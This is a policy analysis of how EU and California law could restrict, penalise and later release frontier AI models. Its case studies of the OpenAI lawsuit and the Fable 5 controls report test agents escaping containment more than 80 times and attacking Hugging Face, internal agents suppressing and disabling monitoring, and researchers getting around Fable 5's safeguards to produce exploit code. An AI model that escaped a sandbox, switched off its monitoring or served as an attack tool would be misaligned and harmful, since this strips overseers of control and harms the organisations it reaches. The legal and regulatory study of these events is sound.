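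Market removal would be much harder to justify on the public evidence. The model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack was internal and never available to customers. Withdrawing OpenAI's commercial models from the European market would not make the company's next test safer, so the measure would probably fail the first part of the proportionality test.

A more suitable measure would require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and prove that the isolation works. The Commission can't request this under (a), because the relevant duties are in Article 55. It could request this as a mitigation under (b), but only after an evaluation, and it has not announced one. Until an AI Office evaluation produces a serious enough result, the Commission can only fine OpenAI for past conduct, restrict or withdraw the wrong models, or accept whatever changes OpenAI agrees to make voluntarily.

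## Penalties and court orders in California

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. He asked a judge to order the company to change its practices. The Commission can't yet take that step regarding the company's testing. If a developer breaks SB 53's rules on dangerous models, that law lets him seek only a civil penalty, which is money a court orders the company to pay to the state.

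### What SB 53 punishes

The penalty rules take up two short paragraphs in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send one to the state;
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

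Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General, not a customer or local prosecutor, can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must follow some of the same rules, including a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

The documents must also be "compliant". A developer would break the law if its framework left out a required topic, such as security for unreleased model weights. A framework that covered every topic but committed the developer to very little would probably still comply, because SB 53 sets no standard for how good the safeguards must be.

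The ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed the ban late in the process by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announces that its test environment is sealed, and its agents escape a week later. The exemption probably protects the company if its engineers had checked the environment carefully and found no flaw, but it does not protect the company if they had warned their managers of one.

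The Attorney General needs the company's internal records to tell these cases apart, but SB 53 gives him no special power to demand them. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law doesn't give the Attorney General a right to see it.

The penalty section doesn't require a warning or give a developer time to correct a violation. It also doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company published its framework 100 days late, the Attorney General could argue for 100 violations, but a judge might well find only one.

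### How the sums compare with the EU's

The Commission could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. At $1.15 to the euro, California would have to prove 690 violations and win the maximum of $1 million for each to reach the same amount. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the EU maximum is €15 million, or about 17 maximum penalties in California. The gap widens as companies grow because California's maximum per violation is a fixed amount.

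These amounts are maximums, and as of early December 2026 no fine or penalty under either set of rules had been publicly reported. A company found by a court to have lied about safety might also lose more money from departing customers than from the penalty. But $1 million is a weak deterrent when compliance delays a product. If a company expects a new model to earn $2 billion a year, each week of delay costs it about $38 million in revenue. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay the penalty than spend another week on the risk assessment its framework requires.

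### What the vetoed bill would have added

*SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A court could have used one to enforce the bill's safety standard, which would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and comparable disasters.

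Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have gone to court before anyone was hurt. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous pathogen, and the developer announces a release date anyway. A judge could have blocked that release under SB 1047, but SB 53 allows it if the developer publishes the required report, describes the risk honestly and hasn't promised in its framework not to release such a model.

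SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and promptly, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. A judge who ordered a shutdown could then have expected the developer to have the means to carry it out, though the Attorney General would have had no way to shut the model down himself. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' training runs.

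| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Forbidden | Not forbidden as such |
| Shutdown | Developer must have the ability | No requirement |
| Injunction sought by the Attorney General | Yes, for a violation | Not provided |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
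| When that penalty applies | Violation causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Any violation on the list, with or without harm |
| Damages | Yes, including punitive damages | Not provided |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Normally to Cal OES within 15 days |

For a model that used $100 million worth of computation, the SB 1047 penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But a developer that neglected its paperwork without endangering anyone would have faced only a court order. SB 53 is stricter in this one respect, because a developer can be penalized $1 million for a missing document even if its model is harmless.

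SB 1047 might not have settled the argument over the Hugging Face attack either, despite Wiener's belief that it would have covered the attack. Its ban on dangerous uses exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The state would have had to argue that the evaluation wasn't reasonable, or rely on duties that applied before training began, such as the duty to have adequate cybersecurity.

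In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not object to injunctions or shutdowns as such, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The expert group he then appointed put most weight on transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and the legislature built SB 53 around some of its recommendations.

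Once lawmakers had dropped the safety standard, an injunction would have had much less to enforce. A judge can't forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model under a law that allows it. But this doesn't explain why SB 53 doesn't authorize orders requiring a developer to follow its own framework. Lawmakers could have authorized such orders without telling any company how safe its models must be.

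### An early accusation under SB 53

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's own framework called for extra safeguards on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex because it was so good at hacking, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

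OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed partly about what OpenAI's framework meant. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. SB 53 doesn't require this, though it would be a sensible standard. The developer first interprets its own framework, and no official has to approve that interpretation. A vaguer framework also makes it harder for the state to prove a violation.

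Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. As of early December 2026, no public report indicated that the accusation had led to a penalty or that California had collected an SB 53 penalty from any company.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

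Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on the company on 30 September. California's Attorney General has a general power to demand documents and testimony when investigating possible violations of state law, and can ask a court to enforce a subpoena if a company doesn't cooperate. Bonta therefore didn't need SB 53 to question OpenAI, although he could have used it to identify which reports the company should already have filed.

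The California Attorney General sued 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unlawful under it if it violates almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A judge can order a company to stop such practices and return money it obtained through them.

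A public nuisance interferes with rights a whole community shares. Traditional examples include a polluted river and a blocked road. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance because it could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. A court can order the party responsible for a nuisance to abate (remove) it.

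Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and abate the alleged nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The orders matter more than the penalties if a court counts each loss of control as one violation. With 80 incidents and two defendants, the total would be:

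80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement to each customer as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty, under the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on false advertising, was only $1,250 per violation, but there were roughly 240,000 violations. Depending on how a judge counts violations, the older law can therefore cost a company far more than SB 53.

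### Does the suit use SB 53?

The complaint does not mention SB 53 in its caption or in its opening pages, which set out the main accusations. The case could still involve SB 53, because a violation of that law would be an obvious example of an unlawful business practice.

Two of the state's accusations, that OpenAI disregarded its internal policies and that it misled customers and the public about its safeguards, closely resemble conduct that SB 53 punishes. But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework, and a misleading statement violates SB 53 only if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework. Cal OES had already concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack. Even if Bonta won on every point, SB 53 would bring the state money but wouldn't change how OpenAI runs its tests.

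Boone reports that the complaint also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in the autumn that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This may fit SB 53 better than the attack does. It could fall under the law's reporting category for deception if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES.

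### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

In its complaint, the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of its experiments, although it had assured the public that it strictly controlled them. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' resources.

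The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control. It could include agents that reached a forbidden website and did nothing there, as well as attacks like the one in July.

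OpenAI's reply supports the milder reading. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases it had identified were low-severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That may be true even if the state's count is right. Hugging Face's investigation found the July attackers had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for those customers but far from a catastrophe. Still, a company that loses control 80 times with little damage may have been lucky, and the state is suing over the risk as well as the damage.

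OpenAI's records should make it easy to check how severe the incidents were, but Bonta alleges that the company won't provide them. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the investigation. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive to the Attorney General's office. The judge may have to resolve the subpoena dispute fairly early, since the lawsuit gives the state a second way to demand the same documents.

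Pusateri also complained that the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI companies have found in their own models. Bot Mutiny cites the BBC as noting that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. The complaint is a weak legal defence, because a company can't usually excuse a violation by pointing to its competitors, but it is a better objection to California's choice of response. The state could have sent the same questions to every large developer and sued only those whose answers were bad. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is by contrast investigating several AI companies at once.

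The case is still at an early stage. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and no ruling had been publicly reported as of early December 2026. OpenAI faces a separate suit from a legal nonprofit, which claims that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit.

### Are general laws good enough?

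The best argument for relying on general laws is that they don't depend on lawmakers predicting the next problem. Lawmakers thought carefully about AI incidents when they wrote SB 53, but less than a year after it took effect, its definitions apparently didn't cover the best-known one. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't mention AI, yet Bonta could use it within months. Nuisance law is also the closest California has to a power triggered by danger, since the state can seek abatement without showing that the company broke a rule about AI.

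A judge also has to approve any restriction. The state must present its evidence, the company can challenge it, and the judge can tailor the order to the problem, such as by requiring an outside expert to inspect a test environment before OpenAI uses it. This protects companies from an overzealous official, which is a concern because the subject is poorly understood and the Attorney General is an elected politician.

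Lawsuits also make information public. The figure of more than 80 losses of control became widely known because Bonta put it in a complaint. The Commission has also asked OpenAI about every breach of containment but hasn't published the answers.

The main drawback is delay. In the best-known California precedent for ordering an industry to clean up a public nuisance, local governments sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000 and reached a $305 million settlement in 2019. An AI developer might release dozens of models over those 19 years.

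A judge can act sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Even this can take months. In May 2020 California sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as independent contractors, and the case moved quickly, but the state didn't win such an order until August. The order never took effect, because an appeals court suspended it and voters exempted the companies from the law in question that November. As of early December, there was no public report that Bonta had asked for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI.

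Litigation also discourages companies from being candid. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office how often it had lost control of its agents, and the number became a prominent accusation against it. The next company asked such a question will probably let its lawyers write the shortest answer they can defend. The AI Office faces the same problem once it opens formal proceedings, but it can do much of its work before then.

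General laws are also vague. A developer that wants to obey the Unfair Competition Law can't look up how well it must isolate a test environment, and may find out only when a judge rules that its precautions were unfair to the public. The judge will have no technical office or scientific panel to consult, and will have to choose between expert witnesses hired by the two sides.

The most serious weakness for a graduated response is the lack of steps between a subpoena and a lawsuit. California has no power to evaluate a model or order specific mitigations before going to court. The Attorney General can fill some of this gap by negotiating. In October 2025, Bonta chose not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company made commitments, some of them on safety. A settlement of the current suit could go further by including testing rules and an independent monitor. But its terms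 would depend on what each side expects to happen in court, so they may reflect the strength of the legal arguments more than the danger of the models.

The legislature could add intermediate steps to SB 53, although the tougher law OpenAI has requested wouldn't include them. The Next Web reports that in August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development and monitor those models for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. These duties would have been well suited to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But none of the changes would let a state official test a model or order a safeguard, so a developer that ignored the new duties would still face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation or another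 lawsuit under general law.

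## Lifting or relaxing a measure

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the Commission or California had restricted a general-purpose model, so nobody had tested the rules for ending such a restriction. Those rules are spread across the AI Act, its implementing regulation, a general law on product checks, EU court procedure and California's ordinary rules on lawsuits.

| Way down | What it requires | Who has to make the case |
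|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments (AI Act, Article 93(3)) | A structured dialogue, an offer of mitigations from the provider of a model with systemic risk, and a Commission decision | Provider, in practice |
| Closure of fine proceedings | The Commission finds no grounds for a fine | Commission, which must prove an infringement if it wants to continue |
| Prompt review | The Commission acted before hearing the provider | Not stated, though the Commission must give its exact grounds |
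| Annulment by the EU courts | A legal error, or a serious error about the facts, in the Commission's decision | Provider |
| Suspension by the EU courts | An arguable case, an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a favourable balance of interests | Provider |
| Settlement in California | Both sides agree, and a judge signs if the terms become a court order | Neither side |
| Change to a California injunction | The facts or the law have changed, or justice calls for it | Whoever asks for the change |

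### Commitments and closure

A provider in a structured dialogue with the AI Office can offer to add safeguards. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

Providers can use commitments more easily to prevent a restriction than to end one. In the European Commission's text of Article 93, the dialogue takes place "before a measure is requested", so it is arguably too late for a provider whose model is already off the market. The Commission could still open a new dialogue about a milder measure and revoke the existing restriction when it accepts the provider's offer. Providers of models outside the systemic-risk class can't use this procedure.

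The Act doesn't specify what standard the commitments must meet, and Christoph warns that accepting vague assurances would show providers that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. A promise to "strengthen biological safeguards" would be almost impossible to enforce. It would be much easier to check whether a provider had kept a promise to have outside experts repeat an agreed set of tests every three months, and to suspend certain features if the model fails.

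The Act also doesn't say when commitments end. EU competition law lets the Commission accept commitments for a specified period, and a careful AI provider would ask for a time limit too. Without one, the provider could still be running an expensive filter in 2032 to address a danger that every free model also poses by then.

Commitments can settle part of a case. On 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted several commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress under the Digital Services Act (DSA), while maintaining that the company was still breaking other parts of that law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission validates certain commitments made by AliExpress*. The Commission could similarly accept an AI model provider's commitment to add a new chemistry filter and continue to investigate its late incident reports.

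The main weakness of commitments is that they reward a company for cooperating even if its model is dangerous. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA and accepted commitments from TikTok on the same day. National Law Review's *Cooperation, Commitments and the Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes the different outcomes less to the infringements than to how each company responded. Giving cooperation this much weight is sensible in cases about advertising records, but it is riskier for AI.

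Closing proceedings is a separate step from lifting a measure. Article 6(1) of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires the Commission to close a case by decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that company can comment first. The regulation sets no deadline, so a provider under investigation can't force the Commission to finish. Closure ends only the threat of a fine. A restriction under Article 93 of the Act comes from a different decision, and neither the Act nor the regulation provides that it ends when the fine case does.

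### Review after an urgent measure

Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires a prompt review after an urgent restriction. This is the only review of a restriction that EU law guarantees, and it is limited. The article doesn't define "promptly", set a test for keeping the measure or require a second review.

Oddly, it also means that a provider that had no hearing gets a review, while one that had 10 working days to comment beforehand has no right to a review, even if it fixes the problem a month later.

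The EU's previous law on product checks, Regulation 765/2008, had a better rule, which required authorities to withdraw or amend a restriction promptly once the company showed that it had taken effective action. The rule gave companies a clear test and put the burden of proof on them. The 2019 regulation replaced those provisions. Its Article 18, the only part that the AI Act applies to model providers, has no such rule.

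### Going to court

The EU courts can annul a restriction if the Commission lacked the power to impose it, broke an essential procedural rule or made a serious mistake about the law or the facts. They give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, so a provider needs more than an expert's different reading of the test results to win an annulment.

Annulment is a poor way to respond to new evidence, because the courts judge a decision on the facts at the time the Commission made it. If a restriction was justified in March and the provider installed a working filter in June, the March decision remains lawful. The provider would have to ask the Commission to repeal it in light of the filter, and then challenge a refusal. If the Commission doesn't respond within two months, the provider can sue it for failing to act. These are general rules of EU law. A judgment under them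 could easily come after the model is obsolete.

A provider can ask for a suspension in the meantime, but lost revenue alone is rarely enough, because the courts usually treat it as harm that money can repair later. The best recent guide is Amazon's case against its classification as a very large platform under the DSA. Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish information about its advertisers in September 2023, but a judge overturned it in March 2024, and Amazon also lost its main challenge in the General Court (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The judge who overturned the suspension accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay. That public interest would weigh even more heavily against an AI company asking to put a possibly dangerous model back on sale.

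### Settlement and injunctions in California

The California Attorney General and OpenAI can settle their lawsuit at any time, on any lawful terms. If they turn the settlement into a court judgment, a judge can enforce it. Settlement is fast because neither side has to prove anything.

If the case ends in an injunction, California law lets either side ask the judge to modify or dissolve it by showing that the facts have materially changed, that the law has changed, or that doing so would serve the "ends of justice". Suppose a judge orders OpenAI to have an outside expert inspect every test environment. Two years later, the company could present evidence that its automatic containment has stopped every escape attempt and ask for yearly inspections instead. The state could also ask for stricter terms.

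California's general law sets a standard for ending an order and specifies who must meet it, while Article 93 leaves this open. An appeal can also help a company sooner than in Europe, because it usually suspends an order that requires the company to do something. Orders that forbid something usually stay in force during an appeal, so a company banned from running certain tests would have to ask the court to lift the ban while it appealed.

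### The way back up

The implementing regulation is much more detailed about returning to enforcement than about leaving it. Under Article 6(2), the Commission can reopen a closed case by decision, including when:

- the measures have proved ineffective;
- the provider has broken its binding commitments;
- the Commission closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
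- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly at EU level.

The word "including" means the Commission can reopen a case for other reasons too. The DSA is narrower. It also allows reopening for false information and broken commitments, but a change in the facts must be "material". *Article 71*, a commentary on the rule, explains that minor variations don't count. The DSA also lets the Commission reopen a case "upon request", as Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* shows, which gives a platform a basis for asking to revisit commitments that no longer make sense. The AI regulation doesn't mention such requests.

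The last ground is the most useful for AI because, after a case closes, someone might build a tool that lets an ordinary model plan cyberattacks. But reopening a case only makes a fine possible again. To restrict the model again, the Commission would need to make a new request under Article 93, with a new hearing unless the matter was urgent.

It is also unclear on what grounds the Commission could fine a provider that broke its commitments. Article 101 doesn't list broken commitments as grounds for a fine. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is a measure requested under Article 93, or it could fine the provider for the original infringement. But there may be no original infringement if the provider offered its commitments in response to a newly discovered danger.

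### What the EU rules leave out

The most obvious gap is in interim measures, for which Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation sets no expiry or review date. An interim measure under the DSA applies "for a specified period of time" and the Commission can renew it if necessary. *Recital 142* of the DSA lets the Commission choose between a measure that lasts until the proceedings end and one with a fixed, renewable term. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, also requires a specified period, according to Prighter's *Interim measures* (2025).

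The Commission couldn't simply copy the option of having a measure end when proceedings close. Under the AI regulation, an interim measure comes before proceedings open, and the Commission has no deadline for opening them. If it never opened any, no closing decision would end the measure. The provider's best protections would then be the case law requiring interim measures to be temporary and, if the provider hadn't had a hearing, the review under Article 18.

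Article 93 has a similar gap for ordinary restrictions. The Commission can impose one where "necessary and appropriate", but the article doesn't require it to check later whether the restriction is still necessary, or to tell the provider what evidence would be enough to end it. A provider has far more to lose when the Commission takes its model off the market than when the Commission designates it, but the Act gives providers a right to request reassessment, after six months, only for designation.

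### ChatGPT in Italy and TikTok Lite

Authorities have already had to decide when an AI model or an online service could return, although under other laws.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. On 11 April the authority set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, change its legal justification for training on that data, let people object and correct errors, and ask users their age. Most of this was due by 30 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

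The Garante let ChatGPT return before OpenAI had met every condition. It gave OpenAI until 30 September to install a proper age-verification system and continued its investigation, which led to a €15 million fine in December 2024 that OpenAI contested. Publishing a list of conditions probably made the quick return possible, because OpenAI's engineers knew what to build. But most of the conditions concerned notices and settings, which anyone can check quickly. A condition that a model must no longer help with biological weapons would take far longer to verify.

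In the TikTok Lite case, a voluntary suspension became a permanent withdrawal. In April 2024 TikTok introduced a scheme in this version of its app that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission feared that the scheme could be addictive, especially for children, so on 22 April it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the scheme through an interim measure. Brussels Signal's *EC torpedoes TikTok rewards programme in latest DSA purge* (2024) reports that TikTok then suspended it voluntarily. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission closed it by making two commitments binding. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) states that TikTok had to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal.

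Closing a case can therefore make a restriction permanent. The commitments ended the case against TikTok but turned a temporary suspension into a lasting ban. TikTok could agree to this because the scheme was new and its main app didn't depend on it. An AI company would be much less willing to give up its best model permanently, so the Commission would probably have to accept a fix instead, which is harder to supervise than a withdrawal.

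### The American controls of June 2026

The closest example to a withdrawal under Article 93 came from the United States. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government's letter ordering this gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

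The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter the company trained, which blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards.

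The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter announcing this left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

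In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. This power is much like Article 6(2), but it covers the restriction itself.

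This case shows that a government can undo a withdrawal within weeks, but it is weaker evidence that a government will do so because the risk has fallen. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the original danger was small, and lifting the controls mostly corrected a mistake. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation. The promise about future models had nothing to do with the flaw in Fable 5, which suggests that bargaining as well as test results influenced the decision to lift the controls.

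The Commission would have had to act differently because it must state its exact grounds, and the principle of proportionality would make it hard to keep one model off the market until its provider made promises about others. It might also have been slower. If it had notified Anthropic on 12 June of a planned restriction and allowed the minimum 10 working days for comments, the comment period would have ended on 26 June, the day the American government began to ease its controls.

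### What doesn't come back

A regulator can lift a restriction with one letter, but that doesn't undo all its effects. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot lost it at the same time, and running sessions began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). A business that spent the weeks without it moving to a competitor's model had little reason to pay to move back in July.

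Fortune (2026) suggested a few days after the shutdown that foreign customers might switch to domestic models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic later told prospective investors that such measures could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome, and that the government might take similar action again. Companies list even unlikely risks in disclosures to investors, so the warning doesn't prove that customers left.

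FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, roughly estimated that lifting the controls undid about half to three-quarters of the harm they had done to Anthropic's prospects in a bad scenario. In that scenario, its estimate of the company's value 90 days after going public recovered from about $627 billion to $720 billion. Its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's model results, but it is plausible that most of the damage was reversible and that much of the rest came from investors knowing the controls could be imposed again.

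Users also got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. That may be justified if the filter stops real attacks, but if the original concern was mistaken, programmers are still having harmless requests blocked because of a government's error long after the government has corrected it.

Officials also have a personal reason to delay lifting a restriction. If they lift it and someone then uses the model to attack a hospital, the public will know who signed the decision. Few people will blame them for keeping an unnecessary restriction for another year, because the losses are spread over thousands of businesses. Better evidence helps them decide, but withdrawing a model from the market removes one source of it, the record of how the model behaves with real customers.

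Partial relaxation is the best answer to this problem. Returning a model to vetted users first, as the American government did with Mythos 5, limits possible harm and provides evidence for the next decision. The Commission could do the same under Article 93 by replacing a withdrawal with a restriction, then loosening the restriction in steps.

### Would expiry dates help?

A restriction with an expiry date lapses if officials do nothing, so the regulator must give reasons to extend it. Without an expiry date, an unnecessary restriction continues until somebody takes the risk of ending it.

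EU product law sets a short time limit on customs holds. A suspicious shipment can enter the market after four working days if it meets the other import requirements and the product-safety authority hasn't asked customs to keep holding it (EUR-Lex, 2024). Under the same article, release isn't proof that the product complies with the law. This principle is useful for AI because it lets a weak case lapse without certifying the model as safe.

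A measure with a fixed end date could expire before the regulator has finished evaluating the provider's fix. Suppose the Commission withdraws for six months a model that gives expert help with nerve agents. The provider delivers a new filter in the fifth month, and a proper evaluation takes eight weeks. If the measure expired on schedule, the model would return before anyone knew whether the filter worked, so providers would have a reason to deliver their evidence late.

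Renewal reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because an overworked office can miss a date or renew everything automatically. The DSA doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a fixed-term measure can be extended indefinitely, though each extension requires a new decision.

The strength of the evidence should decide which rule applies. An interim measure requires only a first look at the facts, so it should last perhaps three months and be renewable with updated reasons. A restriction that follows a full evaluation should continue until the Commission decides otherwise, but the Commission should have to review it by a fixed date, with extra time if the provider withholds access or sends its evidence late. If the Commission missed the date, the restriction would stay in place, but the provider could go to court over the delay.

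The Commission can do most of this without a new law. It can write a time limit into an interim measure, or a review date and a test into a restriction. The test could be that evaluators with access to the weights fail to get useful advice past the new filter. A provider would then know on the first day what it had to achieve, as OpenAI did in Italy after 11 April 2023. Officials could also point to a test they had set in advance if someone later blamed them for lifting the restriction.

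## Speed, staffing and political pressure

A review date helps a provider only if officials finish the review on time. EU law sets few deadlines for the Commission, so the speed of a case depends mostly on how many people work on it and how much the Commission's leaders want a result.

### From first warning to ordered mitigation

Suppose the scientific panel warns that a model on the EU market gives expert help with attacks on power grids. The AI Office wants the provider to add a filter, which the Commission can request only after an evaluation. The table shows a fast and a slow timeline for this case. The law sets a time limit for only two of the steps, and the other durations are assumptions.

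| Step | Limit fixed by law? | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the alert | Yes, at most two weeks once the alert is complete | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Get answers from the provider | No, the Commission sets each deadline | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Consult the AI Board, choose experts and get access | No | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Test the model and write up the results | No | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
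| Draft the measure | No | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Hear the provider | Yes, at least 10 working days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Make the final decision | No | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| **Total** | | **14 weeks** | **58 weeks** |

In the slow version, the AI Office asks the panel for more evidence on the last day of the two-week period, the panel takes three weeks to reply, and the period starts again. The 11 weeks for information are roughly what the Commission gave Microsoft in 2024, from its first question about Bing to its final deadline.

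The hearing is the only wait the law requires. The Commission could therefore finish in less than 14 weeks, for instance by skipping the information request, which isn't a condition for investigating a systemic risk. The law also doesn't stop a case from taking longer than 58 weeks. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a provider can ask for more time before a deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether the extension would harm the investigation.

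The AI Board could cause another delay. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, the AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert. It must also consult the Board before an evaluation. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Waiting for that meeting could delay the AI Office by more than three months, so in an alarming case it would presumably consult the members in writing.

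The provider then has to build the filter. This may be the quickest part, since Anthropic had a new filter running 19 days after the US government's June 2026 order.

The Commission could restrict the model under the urgency exception and hear the provider afterwards, which would be much faster than imposing a fine.

| Route | Fast | Slow | Time limits fixed by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered mitigation | 14 weeks | 58 weeks | Two weeks at most for the alert, 10 working days at least for the hearing |
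| Urgent restriction | 3 days | 3 weeks | None before the restriction |
| Fine | 41 weeks | 103 weeks | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

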